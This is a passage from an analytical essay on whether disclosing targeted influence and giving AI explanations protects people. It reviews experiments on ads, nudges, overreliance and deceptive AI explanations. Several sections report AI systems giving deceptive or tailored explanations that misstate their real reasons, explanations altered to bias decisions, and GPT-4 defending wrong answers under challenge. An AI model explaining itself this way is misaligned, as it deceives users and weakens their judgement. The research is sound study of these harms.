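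This matters for what an explanation should contain, because the evidence suggests that many people would not connect even an accurate, clear label such as "This ad targets extraverts" with themselves. But the women knew that the ads targeted personality types and only had to spot them, unlike people reading a feed. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also did not measure whether women who recognised a targeted ad found it less appealing. The popup studies give some reason to doubt that they would, because people rated matching ads almost as highly even when a popup identified them. Recognising a targeted ad oneself may have a stronger effect than reading a label, but neither team tested that.

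Smith, Carson and colleagues (2024), in *I Know I'm Being Observed*, measured what people did after learning how Facebook had profiled them. They divided 127 Facebook users at an American university, nearly all students, into three groups. The first group watched a video about how targeted ads could harm people like them and how to change the relevant settings. The second watched a version that also showed interests and other information from the viewer's own Facebook ad profile. The third watched a film about Antarctica.

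Over the following ten weeks, people who saw their own profile had about 6.5 times the odds of changing at least one ad setting compared with the Antarctica group. Half of those who made changes did so only after leaving the laboratory, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. But the general video also raised the odds, by a factor of 3.6, and the study could not establish a difference between the two videos. With about 40 people in each group, a difference would have had to be large to show up. Seeing the profile may have made people look harder at how Facebook classified them, since only that group was significantly more likely than the Antarctica group to delete interests that Facebook had assigned to them.

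The researchers showed all participants, including those who had watched the Antarctica film, how to get to the settings page, and few people get that help at home. Castleman and Korolova's test of Facebook's "See less" control also suggested that changing a setting doesn't guarantee different ads.

### Nudges that announce themselves

Behavioural scientists have studied disclosed influence for longer through nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without banning any option or offering much money. The usual example is a default, the option people get if they do nothing. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", which would mean governments have to choose between being open and being effective.

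*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications, covering 15,855 people, that compared hidden nudges with disclosed ones. Disclosure did not weaken the nudges. If anything, people followed disclosed nudges slightly more often, by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

That small benefit may not be real. When Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group without a nudge, they found no difference between hidden and disclosed nudges. Correcting for unpublished results either erased the benefit or more than tripled it, depending on the method. Some of the disclosures asked participants to help the researchers, which would make people more willing to go along. About 88% of the results concern defaults, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

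A review of 87 tests from the University of Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion. Disclosure made the nudge more effective in 38% of the tests and made no difference in 60%. The disclosures that made it more effective were those that explained how the nudge worked, which counts against the idea that explaining an influence weakens it.

Defaults may still influence people after disclosure for reasons that have little to do with manipulation. People may see even a disclosed default as a recommendation, or they may not care enough to change it. Defaults also usually treat everyone alike, so these studies do not show what happens when people learn that a company has targeted their particular weakness.

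### Whether people who know can still be manipulated

Suppose a voter high in openness sees an ad that describes a new bus network as "a bold experiment". A popup warns her that the wording suits her personality. She closes the popup and still likes the plan more than she would have if the ad had called it "a revised timetable". One could say that the campaign manipulated her despite the warning, or that she knew the wording suited her personality and made up her own mind.

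Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and the popup revealed the influence, so they seem committed to the second answer. On this view, the popup worked even though her opinion of the plan did not change, because it was meant only to inform her.

They could also argue that she did not know enough. The popups in Carrella and colleagues' studies did not name openness, point out the words meant to appeal to it or identify the campaign, so much of the influence stayed hidden. This is a fair reply, but if every warning that fails is said to have disclosed too little, no experiment could count against the idea that disclosure protects people. Its defenders would need to say in advance what disclosure would be sufficient. For the bus ad, it might name the trait and the sponsor and show the "revised timetable" version alongside.

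Klenk, who defines manipulation as careless influence, would look at the campaign instead of the voter. By that definition, the campaign manipulated her if it chose "a bold experiment" because the phrase scores well with open people, and did not care whether it told them anything about the buses. A warning from a browser extension cannot change that. This explains well why something still feels wrong after the warning. But the definition leaves most questions about the voter open, since she may have read the whole plan and have excellent reasons for liking it. It also counts a great deal of ordinary advertising as manipulation, because few copywriters choose a slogan to show people reasons to buy.

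In *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), the philosopher Hao Wang goes further, arguing that disclosure can itself be a means of manipulation, because whoever discloses how an algorithm works also tells people what it rewards. For example, once people know what raises their credit score, they start to arrange their lives around it, and because the explanation sounds scientific, they are less likely to ask whether the score rewards sensible things.

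Some of the experiments support this. On the loyalty sites, a true statement about where recommendations came from made people click more. Smith and colleagues' video, which was meant to teach people to resist targeted influence, told an invented story about a student who missed out on job ads, perhaps because of the university's religious affiliation. The researchers fitted this message to their audience by testing three scripts on 11 people and choosing the most persuasive.

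Ulrik Franke replied in a commentary on Wang's article that showing how disclosure shapes behaviour does not show that there is anything wrong with it. Every explanation that works changes what somebody thinks or does. Klenk, in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023), shares Wang's worry but blames the carelessness of whoever makes the disclosure. Using carelessness as the criterion separates the two cases sensibly. Smith and colleagues used fear, but they also taught people where the settings were and showed some of them what Facebook had recorded. A shop that tried several headings and kept whichever got the most clicks would have no such defence, even if every heading were true.

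Klenk's test still applies only to the influencer and does not answer the question about the voter. Her autonomy depends on what she would endorse on reflection, so researchers could ask her. They could show her both versions of the bus ad, explain why she got the one she did, and let her change her rating. Carrella and colleagues recorded people's opinions of an ad just after a warning, but did not ask whether they stood by them. If most people kept their ratings, it would be hard to argue that the campaign had bypassed their judgement. If most lowered them, the popup would have left out something they needed to know.

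## Honest explanations beside an AI's advice

A political ad has no correct rating, so an experiment with warnings can show whether people changed their minds but not whether they judged better. Researchers can measure people's judgement when an AI gives advice on questions with known answers. They count how often people follow wrong advice, which they call overreliance, and test whether an explanation reduces it. Nobody in these experiments is trying to exploit people, and the explanation is an honest attempt to help. If it does little for their judgement, it is unlikely to do more for B, whose shop profits when B gives in.

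### Fluent reasons and bare probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. The first two used RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which a person works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a short text by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had mattered most to the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, while their confidence hardly changed. After the explanation, accuracy was no better, at 48.8%, but confidence rose slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

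The second experiment compared four kinds of AI support. A hundred people, in five groups of 20, each tried ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI support. The others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave each of the eight options. The researchers chose puzzles so that each group with support saw six right answers and four wrong ones from the AI.

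People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. The researchers also measured how often people recovered from the AI's mistakes by rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one. People with written explanations did so in 13 of 80 chances (16.2%), and people with probabilities in 30 of 80 (37.5%).

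*The Persuasion Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that fluent explanations can make people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and can sometimes make those decisions worse. The revised paper is more cautious and reports that recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = .055). If the kind of support made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about one in 18 experiments.

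The comparison has a more serious problem than a narrowly missed threshold. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from another system, DCNet, and the researchers chose the puzzles for each separately. The four puzzles Claude got wrong may simply have been harder for people too. The probabilities could also work as hints. If the AI gives 40% to one shape and 35% to another, someone who doubts the first can try the second. So the experiment provides no evidence that written explanations help with these puzzles, and only weak evidence that they do harm.

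### The same method with questions in words

The third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. This time one model, ChatGPT-5, supplied all the answers, probabilities and AI-written explanations, and it was again right on six of the ten questions. Another group saw explanations written by human experts.

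| Task and support | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape puzzles, AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Shape puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
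| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People with ChatGPT-5's explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. They followed its good answers more often and caught more of its bad ones, but still missed over half. The accuracy gap is large and statistically clear. The result for recovery is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, and one of them is probably a copying error.

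The earlier version suggests that the written explanations suited the logic questions because both are in words, whereas a reader has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into shapes. The prompt may also matter, because the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each answer choice, not just the one it chose. A reader could compare these explanations and notice when the one for the chosen answer was weaker. The probabilities were little use here because ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right.

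### When people could see the whole model

An older and much larger study cast doubt on the idea that people catch more mistakes if they can see how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a pricing model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same estimates from the model, but only some people also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom.

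People who saw a short formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's estimates, which was one of DARPA's goals for explanations. But they did not follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped them. The researchers also showed everyone a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

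The researchers suspected that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula gave them so much to look at. In the last experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. Such a note directs people's attention and need not explain anything about the model.

Several later experiments found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2020 paper from which Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations, found that people relied more on the AI's recommendations even when it was wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 257 medical students making 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy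 by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened real entries to a social-impact competition. The AI's recommendations alone improved their decisions, but adding written reasons only made people follow them more.

Even without explanations, people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found an average shortfall of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination did better where people alone outperformed the AI than where the AI alone outperformed people.

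People would maximise their accuracy in many of these experiments by always obeying the better AI, but they would no longer be judging for themselves. The recovery rate is more informative about autonomy than the overall score, because someone can recover from a mistake only by disagreeing with the AI for a good reason.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer an account that makes sense of most of these results. They argue that people weigh, mostly without noticing, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort, so overreliance is not inevitable.

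They tested this with mazes. A simulated AI recommended one of four exits to people and was correct 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route to that exit, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Writing the route out as "left, up, right" and so on worked no better than giving no explanation. When the researchers turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong answer. People also relied on wrong answers less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

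A simple formula captures the reasoning:

gain from checking = chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake

If catching a mistake is worth 50 cents to someone and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking gains them 10 cents on average. They will check only if avoiding the effort is worth less than that to them. The effort figures below are invented.

| Maze and explanation | Effort of checking | Gain from checking | What the person does |
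|---|---|---|---|
| Large, none | 30 cents | 10 cents | Accepts the answer |
| Large, written directions | 25 cents | 10 cents | Accepts the answer |
| Large, highlighted route | 4 cents | 10 cents | Checks |
| Small, none | 3 cents | 10 cents | Checks |
| Small, highlighted route | 2 cents | 10 cents | Checks |

The highlighted route changes what the person does only in the large maze, because the small one is easy to check without it. If catching a mistake were worth one cent, the gain from checking would be a fifth of a cent, and nobody would check.

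Under the formula, explanations can also backfire, because the gain depends on how often the person thinks the AI is wrong. If a fluent explanation convinces them that the AI errs only 5% of the time, the gain falls to 2.5 cents, and they will not spend even the 4 cents it takes to follow the highlighted route.

On this account, Cohen and colleagues' written explanations did not help with shape puzzles because checking a paragraph against a grid took about as much work as solving the puzzle. They helped with logic questions because the reader could compare a few short sentences with the question. The pricing formula gave people more to read without making the strange apartment easier to spot. This account fits the results well, but none of those experiments measured effort, so it remains an explanation after the fact.

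Wrong explanations were also unusually easy to catch in the mazes, since each contained an error that anyone could see, such as a path that crossed a wall. A mistaken reason for a diagnosis may contain no such visible error. B is worse off still, because even careful study of the product page won't show how many pairs of shoes are in the warehouse.

Dylan Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answers. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a reply from the system that gave the advice is never an independent check on it.

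### Whether people read the explanation

All this assumes that people look at the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that participants often didn't. Each participant predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again.

In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the people shown it did not comply. A few may have read the instruction and decided not to follow it, but most probably never read it.

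They had little reason to look, because in every one of those cases the AI agreed with the choice they had already made. People generally took about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with them. Deciding quickly did not seem to make them less accurate. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestion, and those who made their second choice in under two seconds were right more often than those who took over 20 seconds, presumably because they had easier cases.

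Skipping an AI's explanation when it agrees with you is sensible unless you are both wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that they were generally appropriately cautious, though sometimes too cautious. They passed up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. But when an AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time. Users of a feed or chatbot that tends to agree with them would therefore have few occasions to read its explanations closely, however good those were.

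### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed an idea from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements to make people think. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some people saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make an initial decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

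These obstacles reduced but did not eliminate overreliance, compared with showing the explanation straight away. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they also made people follow the AI less when it was right. People least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most. This supports the suspicion that a shop choosing explanations by customer satisfaction would discard the protective ones. The obstacles were most helpful to people who already enjoyed thinking hard, so those most likely to accept bad advice may benefit least.

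The pricing experiments had a similar result. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before seeing the model, those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

A stricter approach is to hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared showing people an AI's top two answers with asking them to solve parts of the problem without seeing its answers. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, seeing its top answers raised people's accuracy only when it was right. People who worked on the parts did about as well as people with no help, whether the AI was right or wrong, so hiding the answers avoided the harm of showing them but also lost the benefit.

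### Fewer appeals

An explanation could help or hinder someone who has to judge whether to fight a bad decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked in general, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation.

According to the November 2026 ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, confidence in the process rose from 2.82 out of 7 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation.

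The press release presents the fall in appeals as good news for courts. It may also be good for litigants, who can save the expense of an appeal if they learn that the ruling rests on sound reasons. But the fall could also mean that people with good grounds are giving up. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without an explanation, 70 people appeal, including 14 of those 20. With one, only 50 appeal, but that total doesn't show how many of the 20 are among them. If 18 are, the explanation has helped people tell good rulings from bad. If only ten are, it has led four people to give up appeals they had good grounds to bring.

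To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would have to give some people a flawed ruling and test whether the explanation made them more likely to appeal. The press release mentions no such comparison, but two of its findings suggest that people were not mainly assessing the ruling. People cannot tell from a general account of how the AI works whether it got their case right, yet such an account reduced their intention to appeal nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself. Respect, the feeling that the court had taken the person seriously, was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship.

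A court that explains its decision shows some respect, which matters, but the decision can still be wrong. CK, the Austrian woman with the unexplained credit score, won her right to an explanation so that she could contest a decision. An explanation that mainly makes people feel well treated could make them less likely to appeal, even though they still have the right to. This could happen without anyone intending it, but a company could also write explanations for this purpose, as the next section describes.

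### Choices an agent makes without asking

In all these experiments, people knew which question the AI had answered. But AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, also settle questions that their users never thought to ask. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a user's complaint about a navigation app that recommended one route as the best without saying why. An agent that writes a report or builds a website makes dozens of such choices.

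Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tried showing people these choices while the agent was still working. Their paper, *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, describes Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A second AI model reads what the agent is doing and lists decisions the user's instructions left open. If the user asks for an app to organise a potluck dinner, for example, Sidecar might point out the formula the agent chose to calculate how many dishes the guests need. It also suggests ideas to explore and lets the user ask questions, but it cannot change the agent's work.

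Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. Six said they had noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One participant realised from the panel that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished screen.

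Participants felt more involved with Sidecar than without it (5.0 out of 7, against 3.5) and said they had considered more alternatives that they would not have thought of alone (6.0 against 4.0). They also found the work much more mentally demanding (median 5.0 against 2.5). One designer with no coding background wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font, but did not want to hear about the algorithm, which she had deliberately left to the agent.

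These are participants' own ratings after a single hour, and five of them said novelty had played a part. Pu and colleagues tested the whole panel at once, so the list of decisions may account for only part of the result. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of such a list. In a study of 48 people using an agent to analyse data, participants rarely thought of the paths the agent had not taken, but they relied on it less uncritically when they could see those paths.

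Unlike the pricing formula, this kind of explanation gives people a specific point to disagree with. It would suit B well. If B asked an agent to buy running shoes and it noted that it had "ranked shops by delivery speed, not price", B could read the note in seconds and correct the agent in one sentence. The cost-of-checking account suggests that B would read one such note but not thirty, so somebody has to decide which choices are worth showing.

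Whoever decides what an AI explains can still steer people. *Atlas* (2026), which interviewed researchers who use agents, quotes one who called the agent's silent choices "forks in the road". Another, whose agent sometimes listed the options with its reasons, reported taking its top recommendation 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, or the researcher may have taken them largely because they were listed first. One way to test this would be to occasionally list a bad option first and count how often the researcher still took it.

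## Explanations designed to mislead or steer

The explanations in the previous section were meant to help, but people still sometimes followed them to wrong answers. A company can also write an explanation to get people to do what it wants. The explanation itself then manipulates people, and someone who reads it may end up worse off than someone who skips it.

### Reasons that explain nothing

In a well-known 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to use a photocopier ahead of other people. When the request was for a few pages, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 93% agreed if the person added "because I have to make copies". That explained nothing, since everybody at a photocopier has to make copies, but it worked about as well as a real reason (94%). The empty reason made no difference when the request was for twenty pages, perhaps because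 people listen more carefully when they have more to lose.

Psychologists call empty explanations "placebic". Malin Eiband and colleagues tested them in 2019 with a food recommendation app, and participants trusted the app about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one. The study had only 30 participants, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used nearly meaningless explanations to serve the interests of an imagined shop owner who pays for an AI system to send drivers past the shop. Fifty people chose a route from a map that showed the journey time for each option. An AI assistant then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and they chose again.

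One assistant overwhelmed people with true but general remarks about things like topography and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with slower ones. Each persuaded people to switch routes more than 43% of the time, even though they could see the journey times. The rate was 15% for an assistant that recited formulas and 18% for one that flattered drivers on their taste. Afterwards, 78% of participants said they would install one of the two most misleading assistants in their car.

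The assistant that chose its own comparisons shows a weakness in the earlier idea that the shop should have to say why B saw the banner and another customer did not. If the shop can pick the other customer, it can pick one who looked only at hats, and "Because you viewed shoes" is correct again. The shop has to compare B with A, who viewed the same shoes.

A selection of true reasons can also steer people. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023), 129 people each chose repeatedly among three films that software had ranked by how well they should suit that person. Each film normally came with two good points and two bad points taken from customers' reviews. When the lowest-ranked film came with mostly or only good points, the share of people choosing it rose from 32% to 38%. For the middle film, the share rose from 28% to 42%. The margins of error are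 7 to 9 percentage points, so only the result for the middle film is much evidence of an effect.

### Dark patterns and pitfalls

A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks people for someone else's benefit, such as one that lets people start a subscription in one click but makes them click ten times to cancel. In a 2019 paper, *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Michael Chromik and colleagues argued that companies might design explanations the same way. A company that has to explain itself but would rather not could hide the explanation behind several menus, or interrupt people with explanations at bad moments until they stop reading them. It could also use an explanation as advertising space.

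Some products in earlier sections fit these descriptions. TikTok puts its reasons in the Share menu, and the loyalty sites sold more when they said where their recommendations came from. But TikTok may simply have wanted to avoid clutter, and outsiders can rarely tell a company's motive.

Ehsan and Riedl use the term "explainability pitfalls" for the unintended harmful effects of explanations. In their case study, robots explained their actions in different ways, and one gave only numbers that participants could not interpret. People with and without a background in AI still took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, and some thought they could use them to diagnose the robot's failures.

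A pitfall and a dark pattern have the same effect on the person reading the numbers, but the difference matters when deciding whom to blame. Suppose a company adds a confidence score in good faith, notices that customers who see it ask fewer questions, and keeps it for that reason. The pitfall has then become a dark pattern, even though the screen hasn't changed. Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness fits this case well, because the company no longer cares whether the score informs anyone.

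### Wrong verdicts with reasons attached

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations meant to deceive. 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Roughly half the participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and the others also saw a reason for it.

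The language model GPT-3 wrote the reasons, and the researchers selected the most coherent ones. One false headline announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". According to the deceptive explanation, it was true because the organisation involved was launching a bus tour to publicise a campaign on abortion.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), has a larger sample of 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings, but about half of those people rated trivia instead of headlines. The trivia are also less reliable. In one example, "The black box in a plane is black" counts as true, and the supposedly deceptive explanation, that black boxes are orange, is correct.

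| Type of headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of adding a reason |
|---|---|---|
| False | Belief rose by 0.71 points | Rose by another 0.32 |
| True | Belief fell by 1.72 points | Fell by another 0.72 |

Adding reasons made the lies more persuasive, but the verdicts alone produced more than two-thirds of the effect. Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 to 0.40 points. This comparison was not preregistered, and the difference has a fairly innocent explanation. Someone who already thinks a false headline is false can't change their rating much when an honest AI agrees, but can change it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees.

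The researchers then tested whether cognitive reflection, the ability to resist the first answer that comes to mind, protected people. Participants who did well on a short test of it were not significantly less affected by the wrong verdicts, with or without reasons. The researchers suggest that people may have deferred to a system that seemed to be a fact-checker, or that the reasons may have contained facts they couldn't assess.

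People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong verdicts when these came without an explanation. But trust made no significant difference to how much adding an explanation swayed people, so sceptics had no special protection against the explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

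Bad logic in the explanation itself did help. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true even when the verdict is wrong. The bus tour is an example, because an organisation can launch a tour without holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant.

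Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic might protect them, but they did not test this. Logic is a limited defence, because a valid argument can start from a false premise. Current models also make fewer reasoning mistakes than GPT-3, so people will have fewer invalid arguments to catch.

### Wrong answers that sounded expert

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) used a newer model and harder questions. The researchers gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, on subjects from medicine to law, along with an AI's answer and explanation for each question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, and the researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

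The paper's main claim, that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, is true only of the roughly 65% of cases in which participants said they had relied on the explanation. Across all cases, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers.

| Cases | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Participant relied on their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
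| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 |
| Maths and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. People who spot a wrong answer because they know the subject will probably say they relied on their own knowledge, so the first row excludes them and keeps the people who missed the error.

The rows for easy and hard questions are more informative, and they fit the previous section's account based on the effort of checking. People distrusted wrong answers they could check themselves, but not those that took expertise to check. It is less clear why wrong answers to hard questions were rated slightly higher than right ones. The analysis behind these rows treated each rating as independent, although each person gave 40, so it may overstate how certain the smaller differences are.

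Explanations that read like sober expert advice generally kept trust highest, while flattery did worse in most subjects. This can make manipulation hard to recognise by its tone. But the study had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so it can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations.

### Explanations fitted to the person

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, everyone shown a deceptive explanation of a given headline saw the same one. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) instead tailored each explanation to its reader. This comes closest to manipulative prediction, because the system has to infer how someone makes decisions before explaining anything to them.

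The 167 participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers used these to estimate how much weight each person gave to each piece of information. In the main part of the experiment, participants made 50 decisions. Each time they chose, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation of it, and chose again. The prediction was always the AI's real one, but the explanation mixed the AI's criteria with the participant's own:

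weight shown = α × participant's weight + (1 − α) × AI's weight

When α is 0, the explanation reports the AI's real criteria. When α is 1, the AI appears to weigh the criteria exactly as the participant does. Suppose an AI predicts someone's income mainly from their education (weight 0.6) and gives little weight to their working hours (0.1), while the participant gives education 0.1 and hours 0.7. With α at 0.75, the explanation shows education at about 0.23 and hours at 0.55. The participant wrongly concludes that the AI relied most on working hours.

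Participants did three tasks, and the results differed among them.

- Income: participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher.
- Dating: participants predicted whether someone would want a second date. Agreement again rose when α was 0.75 or higher. It also rose at 0.25, but the researchers report no such effect at 0.5, so this may be chance.
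- Reoffending: participants predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. The fitting did not significantly change their decisions, but they trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it.

The reoffending result is only partly reassuring. People seem to have been more careful when a decision could affect someone's freedom, but they still came to think better of an AI that had misreported its reasons. According to the paper's abstract, the fitting also made participants "more uniformly susceptible", so people who would otherwise have been harder to influence may have lost some of their resistance.

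The researchers told participants about the fitting only afterwards, and asked what they thought of it. For the reoffending task, 71.8% found the fitting unacceptable, 95.2% said people should be told about it, and 64.7% wanted this to be mandatory. Participants were more tolerant in the dating task, but they still expected to be told.

Good teachers fit their explanations to their pupils, and researchers in human-centred AI recommend doing the same. A teacher who explains fractions with pizza to one child and with football to another is still teaching both of them fractions, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the reasons themselves. If a company did this to win agreement, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation because it was hidden, and Klenk would because the company didn't care whether the reasons were real.

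A company could also choose explanations based on the decisions they are likely to produce. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a model to predict how people in general respond to an AI's advice and explanations, and used it to alter the explanations. When they altered explanations to encourage biased decisions, people judging incomes were less fair to women, and people judging defendants were less fair to black defendants, than people who saw standard explanations. Participants rated the altered explanations just as transparent and useful as the standard ones.

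Li and Yin also used the method to help people. When they altered explanations to encourage people to accept good advice and reject bad advice, accuracy rose in three of four tasks. Participants did not notice anything odd about these explanations either, so they could not have told from an explanation whether it was meant to help or bias them.

B's shop could do something similar with the uplift calculation it already uses for banners. It would estimate how much each possible explanation would raise B's chance of buying, then show B the one with the largest estimated increase.

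### Checking that an explanation is faithful

One defence is to check whether an explanation accurately describes what the system did. A common measure is fidelity, the share of the system's outputs that the explanation would correctly predict. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, argued that an explanation can score well on fidelity and still hide a system's bias. In their tests, such explanations could lead people with relevant professional knowledge to trust a system they should not have trusted.

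Suppose, for example, that the bank that turned down a woman for being a woman has 100 female and 100 male applicants, and rejects all the women and none of the men. Ninety-five of the women and five of the men work part-time. The explanation "we reject part-time workers" would match 190 of the 200 decisions, a fidelity of 95%, without mentioning sex.

An auditor with access to the bank's model could do better by changing only an applicant's sex and checking whether the model's output changes. A similar check would catch Yang and colleagues' fitted explanations, because the weights shown to the participant differ from the ones the AI used. But customers don't have the access these checks need, which is why CK's case was partly about who could see Dun & Bradstreet's formula.

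Language models make such checks harder. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, distinguish explanations that are factually wrong from ones that are unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation might say that a film service recommended *The Bourne Identity* "because it is an action movie with a spy", when the service actually recommended it because other fans of spy films had liked it. The film does have a spy in it, so fact-checking would not reveal the problem. When a language model chooses the recommendations itself, Maes and colleagues consider it debatable whether anyone can get a true account of why it chose them.

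Even a perfect faithfulness check would fail to flag the selected film reviews, because every point in them came from a real reviewer. It would also pass the explanation "Because you viewed shoes". Faithfulness checks can catch false reasons, but someone also has to check which true reasons the company left out.

### Getting the explanation from someone else

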